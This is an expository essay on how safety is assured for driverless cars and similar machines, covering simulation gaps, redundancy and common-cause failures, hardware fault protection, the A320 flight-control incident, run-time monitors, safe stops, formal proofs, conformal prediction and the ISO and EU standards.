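Simulation can't find dangerous cases sooner if they depend on something missing from the simulator. Feng and colleagues state in their 2023 paper that the estimate is unbiased if q(x) is above zero wherever a crash could really happen. If nobody has modelled ice, q(x) is zero for every icy trip, so the simulator will never produce a crash on ice to weight.

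Real simulators leave out some driving conditions. For their 2021 highway study, Feng and colleagues built their traffic from recordings made on dry roads in daylight. The 2023 version models road shape and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather.

Engineers can add ice to a simulation once they notice it is missing, and they can use weather records to estimate how often roads freeze. Koopman's construction worker with a stop sign on a loose pole is harder. They could simulate that scene and see what the car does, but they would have to guess how often it occurs, and a wrong guess would give the scene the wrong weight. They can't simulate a danger nobody has thought of, or estimate its probability.

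A simulator can underestimate the crash rate even if the conditions it leaves out are rare. Suppose it correctly predicts one crash per 10 million miles from the conditions it models. If one real mile in 100,000 contains a condition it leaves out, and the car crashes in 5% of those miles, that adds five crashes per 10 million miles. The true rate is then six times the simulated one, and running more simulations would not reveal the difference.

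Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This supports simulating ordinary traffic thoroughly, especially for a system like Autoware that still fails at basic skills. The finding is less reassuring for a car that rarely crashes, because as engineers fix the common problems, conditions missing from the simulation will account for a growing share of the remaining danger.

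### Can simulators learn the missing ingredients?

Engineers can avoid choosing a scenario's contents themselves by building it from field logs, which record whatever happened on the road, whether or not anyone expected it. They can also train a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene will continue and can generate new ones. In principle, such a model could combine details that no engineer would have thought to list.

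There is good evidence that recordings help with ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues used 11,701 real cut-ins from a public driving dataset to choose which cut-ins to test. In the 2021 highway study, simulated traffic based on recordings closely matched the speeds and gaps between vehicles on real roads. Two standard hand-written models of driver behaviour produced much less natural traffic, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair because other researchers had tuned those models on data from Virginia and Shanghai.

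The evidence is weaker for rare events, which are the reason for using a simulator. The Michigan team had large sets of recorded driving and still had to add human errors and tune them to crash records. A world model trained on similar recordings could have the same problem. It might generate kangaroos, but how often it did so would depend on its training data and might not match how often they appear on Australian roads. Liu and colleagues say that world models have shown potential for making simulated sensor data and human behaviour more realistic, but that closing the gap with reality needs more research.

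Companies could test this by training a world model on logs up to a certain date, then checking whether it generates the kinds of surprise that their cars met in the following year, and about as often. The surprises it missed would give a rough measure of how much the simulator leaves out. A Good–Turing estimate from the cars' logs could indicate how likely their next surprise is to be of a kind they haven't met.

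## How far do redundancy, monitors and safe stops help?

Simulators leave out dangers nobody has thought of, so engineers also design machines to cope with failures they haven't predicted. Backup components and cross-checks work very well against a random fault in one part, but much less well against a mistake that all the copies share. A safe stop helps only if enough of the machine still works to carry it out.

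### Protecting the chip and the network

| Protection | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One flipped bit in a stored word | Wrong results that the processor itself produces | About 12.5% more memory |
| Paired processors | A fault in one of the two | Software mistakes, and faults that affect both identically | A second processor |
| Majority voting | A fault in one of three channels, without stopping the machine | Mistakes that two or more channels share | Two extra channels and a voter |
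| Range checks | Impossibly large values | Wrong values that look normal | A little extra computation |

Error-correcting memory adds check bits to each stored word. Each check bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The groups overlap, so when one bit flips, the combination of failed checks identifies it and the memory can flip it back. For a 64-bit word, seven check bits are enough to locate a single flipped bit, and an eighth distinguishes one flipped bit from two.

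*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) points out that this doesn't protect the processor's registers and cache, which hold the numbers it is working on. Daniels helped write the landing gear software for the Airbus A380, which stored three copies of all critical data. One copy was inverted, with every 0 stored as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, so a fault that cleared all three copies to zero would leave an obvious mismatch.

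Paired processors run the same program while a circuit compares their outputs. According to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), this is still the dominant protection in ASIL D, the strictest safety class for cars. The two processors usually run slightly out of step, by one or two clock cycles according to *Dynamic Lockstep Processors for Applications with Functional Safety Relevance* (2021). A voltage dip then affects them at different points in the program, so any errors should differ (*Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023)). If both processors were in exactly the same electrical state, they could make the same error, and the comparison would not detect it (*SafeLS* (2023)).

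Running the program twice on one processor avoids the cost of a second processor but takes twice as long. A network that needs 30 milliseconds per camera frame would need 60, which is too slow for a car that receives a new frame every 50 milliseconds. Engineers could instead protect only the most sensitive circuits, but on the Ethos-U55 chip, some of these differed depending on which network was running.

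When two processors disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is right. The machine can repeat the calculation or stop. With three processors, the two that agree can outvote the third, and the machine can carry on.

Range checks take much less computation. A method called Ranger records the largest value that each layer of a network produces on part of its training data, then clips anything larger. This removes the enormous numbers that a flipped exponent bit can cause. Ranger helps little on chips that calculate with 8-bit whole numbers, because each layer already clips its output to the 8-bit range. In the networks that *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) examined, Ranger's limits were the same as that range's, so it almost never caught a wrong value.

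Designers can also build the limit into the network. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) compared networks that used ReLU, which has no upper limit, with networks that used activation functions that have one. After a flip in the top exponent bit, the average error rate was 35% with ReLU and 15% to 18% with the limited functions, which is a useful improvement but far from full protection.

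A small checker network can compare its answers with the main network's to catch errors that stay within the normal range. The 2026 attack study tested one called DeepDyve after corrupting the main network's stored numbers. DeepDyve flagged nearly every input, but it responded by running the main network again, which gave the same wrong answer because the numbers were still corrupt. A machine in this state has to reload its model from a clean copy or hand control to something else.

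### The limit set by common causes

Suppose two channels can each control a machine alone, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during a given hour. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 10^(−5) × 10^(−5) = 10^(−10). Now suppose that 2% of each channel's failures come from something that disables both, such as a power surge. The chance that both fail becomes:

0.02 × 10^(−5) + (0.98 × 10^(−5))² ≈ 2 × 10^(−7)

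That is 2,000 times the independent figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared failures:

| Share of failures that disable both channels | Chance that both fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^(−10) | 100,000 times |
| 0.1% | 10^(−8) | About 1,000 times |
| 2% | 2 × 10^(−7) | 50 times |
| 10% | 10^(−6) | 10 times |

Adding a third channel that could also control the machine alone would cut the figure for independent failures to 10^(−15). But if the shared causes disable all three channels, the real figure stays at about 2 × 10^(−7). Cutting the shared portion from 2% to 1% would help more, because it would lower the real figure to about 10^(−7).

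Engineers can do a lot to keep a single physical cause from disabling more than one channel. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults are independent if the channels have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. They don't consider this reasonable for design flaws, which can be present in more than one channel however well the channels are shielded.

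Testing can't easily show how often redundant channels will fail together. Butler and Finelli take two programs that each fail about once every 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the programs were independent when joint failures were 1,000 times as frequent as they thought.

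### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Separate teams can write the same program without talking to one another to avoid shared design flaws, but their versions still don't fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level, and later experiments had similar results.

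This can happen even if the teams don't copy each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose no version ever fails on 99% of inputs, and each version has a 7% chance of failing on the other 1%, which gives the same overall failure rate of 0.07%. Two versions then fail together on 0.01 × 0.07² = 0.0049% of inputs. Multiplying their overall rates would give 0.000049%, which is 100 times too low, even though neither version's result on a hard input affects the other's.

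Separate versions can still help. Burns and Littlewood point out in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that, in the same experiment, a majority vote among three versions brought considerable benefits on average. They also mention aircraft flight controls and railway signals with this kind of design that have proved very reliable in long service. But nobody can calculate how reliable such a system is by multiplying its versions' failure probabilities.

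Learned models have even more in common. Two companies' pedestrian detectors may have different designs, but if both were trained on few images of people in yellow clothing, both may miss the same construction worker. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

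The hard-input problem also applies to driving, though the 60% figure doesn't carry over. Fog, glare and half-hidden pedestrians are difficult for any network that relies on a camera, so a second camera network is a weak backup in those conditions. A radar channel is a better backup in fog because it works on a different physical principle. But it still shares the car's power supply, and both channels may be built on the same mistaken assumption about what counts as an obstacle.

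### The Airbus A320 and its flight-control software

A recent aviation case shows how a random fault and a shared design flaw may combine. It involved the Airbus A320, whose flight controls use conventional software, not AI, and run on several computers that check one another's output.

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to an account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

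AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* quotes JetBlue's fault report, which identified the second of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) as the cause. These computers help control pitch and roll. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigator BEA, adds that the dive probably happened during a switchover between ELACs.

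Four weeks later, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) told airlines that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. Earlier software versions didn't have the problem, so airlines had to return both computers to version L103+ before the next flight. The European and US regulators made this mandatory the same day. Airbus (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the change by December 1. The work was quick for most of them, since FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) allows three hours of labour per aircraft.

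Solar radiation is a doubtful cause of the incident. Airbus (2025) had said that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt flight-control data. But University of Surrey researchers, quoted in ADS's *UK airlines minimise A320 maintenance disruption*, found that radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal that day, and called Airbus's wording "somewhat puzzling". In *Single Event Upset*, Belgium's solar data centre (SIDC) agrees that no solar particle storm was under way, and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the most plausible cause.

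Even the cosmic-ray explanation is an inference, which Airbus reached by testing possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruling out everything except a particle strike, according to SIDC. This method identifies the right cause only if it is among those considered. Lawyers for injured passengers who have sued JetBlue and Airbus favour the switchover as an explanation (AirlineGeeks, *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*). Both explanations could be right, because a corrupted computer might trigger a switchover.

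Official documents are more cautious than the headlines. The NTSB's account mentions a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor and says the investigation is ongoing. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which the European regulator issued in July to replace its emergency order, still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" and doesn't mention radiation.

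Old software could protect against particles that flip bits in a chip because it may not act on the flipped bits, although it can't prevent the flips. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggests that version L104 might contain a new rule that moves the elevators under certain conditions, and that corrupted data could make those conditions appear to be met. Daniels guesses that the new function lacked a cross-check from another channel. According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update designed to protect against in-flight loss*, the update was meant to improve safety by protecting against loss of control.

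If Ladkin or Daniels is right, a particle randomly hit one computer and exposed a weakness shared by every aircraft with the new software. An analysis that counted computers and multiplied their failure rates would have missed that weakness. The other safeguards did help somewhat, since the autopilot recovered within seconds.

An earlier Airbus accident had a better-established cause. In 2008, a Qantas A330 pitched down violently, injuring more than 100 people. Only one of the aircraft's three units for measuring its angle to the airflow was faulty. But according to SIDC, Australian investigators found that the flight-control software could respond to two false spikes from that unit if they came about 1.2 seconds apart. The two healthy units did not prevent this because the software combined the three readings badly.

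Solar storms could still make redundancy less reliable in future. AlphaGalileo's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* describes a Surrey study in which bit flips in aircraft electronics rise from a few per hour to thousands per hour in extreme storms. Voting among three channels works because two are unlikely to be wrong at once. If every channel is hit 1,000 times as often and recovery time stays the same, two will be wrong at once about a million times as often. The storm would also affect many aircraft or drones at the same time.

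### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Redundant hardware can't help when the hardware is working but the network is given a scene it was never trained for. A run-time monitor is meant to detect such scenes while the machine is operating. It might measure how far a new image is from the training images, or run several networks and check whether they disagree. A simple monitor checks only the network's confidence score, which can be high even when the network is wrong.

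Engineers can show any such monitor plenty of familiar scenes, but not a representative sample of unfamiliar ones, because they don't know what those are. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that in some settings, such as when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no learning method can reliably separate the two. They also found narrower conditions under which one can. This makes monitors more promising for a warehouse, where engineers can restrict what the robot might meet, than for a city street.

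A monitor can also rate unfamiliar inputs as familiar. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained models on small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses to estimate how likely an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than the kinds of photographs they had been trained on. A monitor that flagged only unlikely images would have let the house numbers through.

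False alarms are a further problem, because dangerous surprises are rare. Suppose a car meets one every 10,000 miles, and its monitor checks one scene per mile. The monitor catches 95% of the surprises and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary scenes. Over 10,000 miles, it would give about one correct alarm and 100 false ones. If the car stopped at every alarm, it would stop about once every 100 miles, almost always unnecessarily. Engineers could raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor would then miss more of the real surprises.

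How disruptive a false alarm is depends on the machine's response. Slowing from 30 to 20 miles per hour for a few seconds causes little disruption on an empty street, so a car can do it often. Engineers can reserve full stops for stronger evidence, such as a monitor alarm that coincides with a disagreement between radar and camera.

Unfamiliar scenes aren't always dangerous, either. A parade float may be unlike anything in the training data but still easy to avoid. Familiar scenes can also be dangerous. Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' lights were still flashing. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would have had nothing to flag, because school buses look familiar.

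### Handing over to a simpler controller

A machine can also carry a backup controller that is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. The learned model stays in control while the machine is in a state from which the backup could bring it to safety. If the machine is about to leave those states, the backup takes over.

The car in the earlier braking example needs 26.25 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, so its backup has to take over when an obstacle is still at least that far away. If the backup takes over a tenth of a second late, the car is 1.5 metres closer and hits the obstacle at about 4 metres per second. The switching logic therefore has to be as trustworthy as the backup.

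Burns and Littlewood use this kind of design to get around the problem of dependent failures. They don't ask how often the simple channel fails. They ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that it contains any flaw that could ever make it fail. The system's failure rate is then at most:

failure rate of the complex channel × probability that the simple channel is imperfect

Multiplying is valid here because the simple channel's design either has a flaw or doesn't, regardless of whether the complex channel is working. The result is an upper limit on the failure rate because it assumes that an imperfect simple channel would fail every time it was needed. If the complex channel fails once every 1,000 hours and the simple channel has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once every 100,000 hours.

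To reach one failure per 100 million hours with the same complex channel, assessors would have to be 99.999% sure that the backup was perfect. It is hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence. Both numbers also come from human judgement, so one misunderstanding could make them both too optimistic.

Burns and Littlewood apply the method only to missed deadlines, such as a control command that arrives too late, and assume the deadlines themselves are right. For a driverless car, perfection would have to mean something like "always brakes in time for a detected obstacle on a road with enough grip". Engineers might well be able to prove that, but the proof wouldn't cover ice or a pedestrian whom no sensor detected.

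A backup can also cause harm. If a false radar echo makes a car's backup system brake hard on a freeway, the driver behind may not be able to stop in time. A reactor's protection system can shut the plant down at the first sign of trouble with little danger to anyone, but a car in traffic has no equally safe option.

### When is it safe to stop?

The minimal risk condition is the safest state a machine can reach when it can no longer continue operating. A warehouse robot can usually reach it easily by cutting power to its wheels and staying where it is, provided it isn't holding a heavy load above someone or blocking a fire exit. A delivery drone can't switch off its motors in the air, so it needs power, position data and working controls until it has landed, and it has to find a clear place to land.

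Cars fall in between, because stopping is normally safe in a quiet residential street but creates a new hazard in a freeway lane, on a railway crossing or in a tunnel during a fire. The robotaxis that stalled in the San Francisco power cut also showed that stopping can be safe for one car but block a street when many cars do it.

Reaching a better place to stop usually requires more of the car to be working. Suppose a car develops a fault at 30 metres per second on a freeway, and the nearest shoulder is 400 metres ahead. If it immediately brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it stops in a live lane after 10 seconds and 150 metres. To stop on the shoulder, it has to hold its speed for about eight seconds before braking, so it needs working steering and some view of the road for about 18 seconds. A car that has lost one camera could probably do this, but one that has lost all its sensors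 may have to stop in its lane.

The car also has very little time to react. The car industry calls the time between a fault and the hazard it could cause the fault-tolerant time interval. In the OpenPilot simulations, the worst steering faults created a hazard in 1.3 seconds on average. Restarting a computer would take far longer, so a backup has to be running already. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* describes one way to do this, a "safety island" of separate processor cores that monitor the main computer and manage the change to an emergency state.

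Whatever triggers the stop must not also disable it. Imagine that a car's main driving system fails once every 10,000 hours and the stopping system fails 1% of the times it is needed. If the two are independent, the car fails to stop safely once every million hours. But if 10% of the main system's failures are power losses that also disable the stopping system, the figure becomes:

(1 ÷ 10,000) × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = about one every 92,000 hours

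A separate battery for the brakes might therefore achieve more than years of work on the stopping software.

Backup equipment can also break without anyone noticing, because it sits idle most of the time. If a backup brake controller breaks at random once every 10,000 hours on average and mechanics test it only after a year of continuous use, it will be broken about a third of the time. If they test it every 24 hours, that falls to about 0.1%. Frequent testing is one of the cheapest improvements available to a taxi fleet, because the taxis return to their depot regularly.

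Even when all the equipment works, the software can choose the wrong way to stop. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the robotaxi came to a complete stop, then tried to pull over, travelling about 20 feet with the person underneath it. Pulling out of traffic after a collision is usually sensible, but here the software needed to recognise an unforeseen situation, which no spare brake or processor could have done.

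## Which guarantees can be made, and on what assumptions?

A guarantee about chips or brakes would not have helped in the Cruise case either. Every guarantee that manufacturers can now offer covers only some of the ways a machine can go wrong, and only while its assumptions hold.

| Guarantee | Promise | Main assumption | Effect of an unforeseen condition | Effect of a hardware fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
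| Hardware target (ISO 26262) | Random faults rarely cause a dangerous failure | Engineers know how parts fail and how often | Outside the promise | Within the promise, if the analysis includes that kind of fault |
| Proof about a neural network | Outputs stay within limits for a range of inputs | The chip uses the right weights and calculates correctly | May push the inputs out of range | Can make the proof irrelevant |
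| Proof about a controller | The machine stays in safe states | The model of brakes, sensors and road is right | Can make the model wrong | Can make the model wrong |
| Conformal prediction | Errors stay within a margin at a stated frequency | New scenes resemble the calibration scenes | The margin may be too small | The margin may be too small |
| Acceptance criterion (ISO 21448) | Overall risk stays below a chosen level | The tests represent later use | Counts only if it turns up in testing | Mostly left to ISO 26262 |

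### A budget for broken hardware

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard on how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how hard the hazard is to control. In the rating table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, only the top rating on all three leads to ASIL D, the strictest class. Lowering any one rating by one step gives ASIL C. Driverless cars tend to fall into the stricter classes because no driver can regain control.

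The class limits how often random faults may violate a safety goal, such as "don't brake without a reason". *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the limits as 10 FIT (failures per billion hours) for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL C and B. Engineers divide the limit among the parts, so if the control computer uses 3 of the 10 FIT, the sensors, wiring and everything else share the other 7. For a million cars that each drive an hour a day, 10 FIT allows three to four violations of each safety goal a year.

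The calculation is only as accurate as its failure rates. By the rough estimate from Google's data, chips average about 900 silently wrong results per billion hours. If car chips had the same rate, and one wrong result in 90 was dangerous, silent corruption alone would use up the 10 FIT allowance.

ISO 26262 also takes the car's specification as given. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses potholes as an example. If the specification doesn't require the car to adapt its speed to a bad road surface, engineers following the standard will never look for failures to do so.

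This approach is hard to extend to a learned model. According to Werling and colleagues, the standard expects engineers to resolve every error they identify, which makes sense for a wiring mistake. But if a pedestrian detector has to find everyone within 50 metres and estimate their distance to within a metre, intensive testing will always turn up someone it misses or whose distance it gets wrong.

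Meeting the hardware limit doesn't show that the car's overall risk is acceptable, either. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, point out that ISO 26262 never specifies what level of risk is acceptable or how far its measures reduce the risk. This caused little trouble for driver assistance, because the human driver's abilities served as the reference.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

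Engineers can prove a property of a neural network if they can express it as limits on numbers. The last layer of the small steering network described earlier multiplies inputs of 0.8 and 1.0 by weights of 0.5 and −0.3, which moves the car 10 cm to the left. If noise can change each input by up to 0.1, the largest possible output is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.18 metres, and the smallest is 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.02 metres. The car will move between 2 and 18 cm to the left for every input in that range. Testing individual inputs cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many of them.

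The method, called interval arithmetic, works less well on large networks because it ignores how values are related. Suppose two units always output the same number, somewhere between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it anywhere between −2 and 2. Over many layers, the limits can become too wide to be useful. Exact methods avoid this by treating each ReLU that could be on or off as two cases, but 50 such ReLUs give about 10^15 combinations. Software can rule out many of these at once, but checking the rest can still take too long.

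These proofs also cover less than people want to know. Engineers can prove that a detector gives the same answer when a particular photograph gets slightly noisier, because "each input changes by at most 0.1" is easy to write as mathematics. "Any picture of a pedestrian" isn't easy to write that way, so they can't prove that the detector will recognise every construction worker in yellow clothing.

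A hardware fault can break a guarantee even if its proof is correct. If the sign bit of the first weight flips, the car moves 70 cm to the right. The proof covered the weights the engineers chose, but the chip is now using a different one.

### A guaranteed stopping distance, and how it fails

A proof about a controller can avoid the problem of defining a pedestrian by starting from the moment the sensors report an obstacle. The braking figures for one such proof come from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. For a car with seated, belted passengers, it assumes that braking starts after 0.1 seconds, takes another 0.3 seconds to build up, and then slows the car by 6 metres per second every second.

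At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the car covers:

1. 1.7 metres before braking starts.
2. An extra 2.5 metres because the brakes take time to build up, equivalent to half of the 0.3 seconds at full speed.
3. 16.7² ÷ (2 × 6) = 23.1 metres at full braking.

The total is 27.3 metres. If all the assumptions are right, the car is guaranteed to stop before hitting any stationary obstacle that the sensors report at least that far ahead. The table shows what happens when one assumption is wrong and the obstacle is exactly 27.3 metres away.

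| What actually happens | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is as assumed | 27.3 m | 0 km/h |
| Poor grip limits braking to 4 m/s² | 38.9 m | 35 km/h |
| Ice limits braking to 1.5 m/s² | 96.8 m | 52 km/h |
| Braking starts half a second late | 35.6 m | 36 km/h |
| A fault halves the braking force | 50.5 m | 42 km/h |

A half-second computer delay does about as much damage here as losing a third of the grip. The proof is correct in every row, but its assumptions hold only in the first.

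Engineers can make the guarantee hold on ice by assuming the road is always icy. The car would then have to stay below about 31 km/h to stop within 27.3 metres, even when there is no ice. The car could instead estimate the grip and adjust its speed, but the guarantee would then depend on the estimate.

The regulation itself has this problem. It uses the same figures to set the shortest warning at which a car must still avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in, 1.64 seconds at a relative speed of 60 km/h. The Commission wants cars to meet this requirement in all environmental conditions. But braking at 6 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of about 0.61, far more than ice provides. In practice, a manufacturer would have to exclude icy roads from the car's ODD.

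### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a margin around its next answer. Suppose engineers compare the distance estimates of a car's neural network with the true distances in 999 scenes that weren't in its training data. If the 990th smallest error is 1.4 metres, each new estimate will be correct to within 1.4 metres at least 99% of the time.

This is because, if the new scene is no different in kind from the other 999, the model's error on it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 errors. The chance that it is among the 990 smallest is therefore 99%. The result holds for any model, although a bad model will need a wide margin.

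The 99% guarantee is an average over all scenes. If 5% of scenes are foggy and every failure happens in fog, the margin fails in 20% of foggy scenes. Engineers can calibrate a separate margin for fog, but they can't do this for conditions they haven't thought of.

The method also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new scene and the calibration scenes could be swapped without making a difference. Pan and colleagues warn that dependence in streaming data breaks the simple version of this assumption. At 20 frames per second, a 1% miss rate could mean one bad frame every five seconds, which the next frame would probably correct, or 36 consecutive bad seconds every hour. A dirty lens or a fading lidar also breaks the assumption, because the calibration scenes came from clean, fully working sensors.

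Conformal prediction also doesn't make rare events easier to measure. To guarantee at most one miss in a million with a useful margin, engineers would need at least 999,999 calibration scenes.

### How much risk is acceptable?

ISO 21448 leaves the manufacturer to choose an acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles for doing so. The manufacturer can require that the new system be at least as good overall as what it replaces, that its benefits outweigh the risks it adds, or that its risk be as low as reasonably practicable. It can also compare the risk with people's natural death rate. The choice matters because a car that saves 100 drivers and kills ten extra cyclists reduces total deaths, but cyclists might not accept it.

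The EU regulation suggests a figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify other measures. This is considerably stricter than the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, which is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours at an average of 25 miles per hour. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the EU figure would take about 30 million hours without a death.

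If a car had ten ASIL D safety goals, each at its limit of 10 FIT, and every violation killed someone, hardware faults would use up this whole allowance and leave none for the model's mistakes. Most violations won't kill anyone, but somebody has to estimate how many will, and the calculations are separate in the two standards.

Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, finds the binding part of ISO 21448 thin compared with other standards. The standard reduces the severity and controllability of a hazard to yes-or-no questions and leaves out how often the car is exposed to it, without explaining why that is enough. Werling and colleagues object that the standard suggests dividing the whole car's risk criterion into performance targets for its components but is vague about how. According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended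 Functionality Analysis* (2026), the earlier work it reviews never examined whether a component that meets its target under one condition also meets it under another.

### One estimate for faults and performance limits

Werling and colleagues try to fill the gap between the standards with a framework that covers hardware faults, software faults, performance limits and gaps in the specification in one risk estimate. BMW used the framework to develop and approve its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road.

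One of its examples is a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar that brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. To allow for the small sample, the researchers estimate the chances of a miss as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10^(−5)

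Testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many as are needed with this design and these assumptions.

The most important assumption is that the sensors miss pedestrians independently. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is hidden from two sensors at once. The true failure rate is then at least nine times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that no such pedestrian appears among the 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues call this only a first analysis, and their framework also includes simulation, field monitoring and a separate step for dependent performance. But the process begins with a list of hazard scenarios, so the estimate omits any hazard that isn't on the list.

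Khlaaf argued in 2023 that techniques for hardware safety do not carry over to learned models, and the argument was circulating again in 2026. Engineers know what a hardware part should do, how often it fails and how long it takes to repair, but they know these things less clearly for a model. Analysing components one by one also misses failures caused by components that each work but are dangerous in combination. Khlaaf prefers to start from the harm a system could do to other people. A driverless car, for example, might be forbidden to cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another driver to brake or swerve harder than a set limit.

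Pan and colleagues think the established methods remain usable if engineers reinterpret them, for example by treating retraining as a repair. Their view is closer to Khlaaf's than it looks. The BMW example counts missed pedestrians in a representative sample rather than treating each miss as a broken part. Khlaaf's objection is much stronger when engineers have no such sample, or when they multiply error rates without evidence that the errors are independent.

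### How a safety case joins the pieces

Suppose a company claims that its car won't hit stationary obstacles within its ODD. The proof covers the stopping distance, but the company also needs evidence that:

- the sensors report obstacles at least 27.3 metres away
- the computer and brakes respond as assumed
- the road has enough grip
- engineers haven't overlooked another way for the car to hit something

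A safety case sets out how these claims support the conclusion and how doubts about them add up. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four claims, confidence in the conclusion may be as low as 80%. Test miles can strengthen the claim about the sensors, but the claim that nothing has been overlooked will always depend partly on judgement.

UL 4600, as quoted by Salem and colleagues, requires a calculated incident probability to come with a level of confidence for the whole chain of causes. Companies also have to identify and document hazards. The safety indicators they track after release can reveal a false assumption before anyone is hurt. For example, the safety case might assume that the brakes fail to reach a deceleration of 6 m/s² no more than once in 100,000 km. If the fleet's records show that this happens every 10,000 km, the safety case needs revising even if the cars have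 hit nothing.

Some indicators seem to give warning of crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research to the UN working group on automated driving that used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Such an indicator would detect a car following too closely, but not one that keeps a safe distance and drives into floodwater.

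ISO/PAS 8800 shifts the focus from program code to training data and tools. Werling and colleagues complain that it assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into an error rate for the AI component. That conversion is the hard part for a self-driving car. The document also covers measures during operation, which matter because new conditions can make the training data out of date. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 also requires a field-monitoring process.

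### What EU and UN rules require

The EU regulation covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on predefined routes and in car parks. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. Vehicles must diagnose their own faults, recognise the limits of their operational design domain and make a controlled stop when they can't continue. They must also handle "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations, so the rules don't guarantee safety in unforeseeable ones. But manufacturers need processes for dealing with worn sensors and new traffic scenarios throughout a vehicle's life. Approval authorities check the manufacturer's safety argument through documents, audits, spot checks and tests, and the manufacturer remains responsible for safety afterwards.

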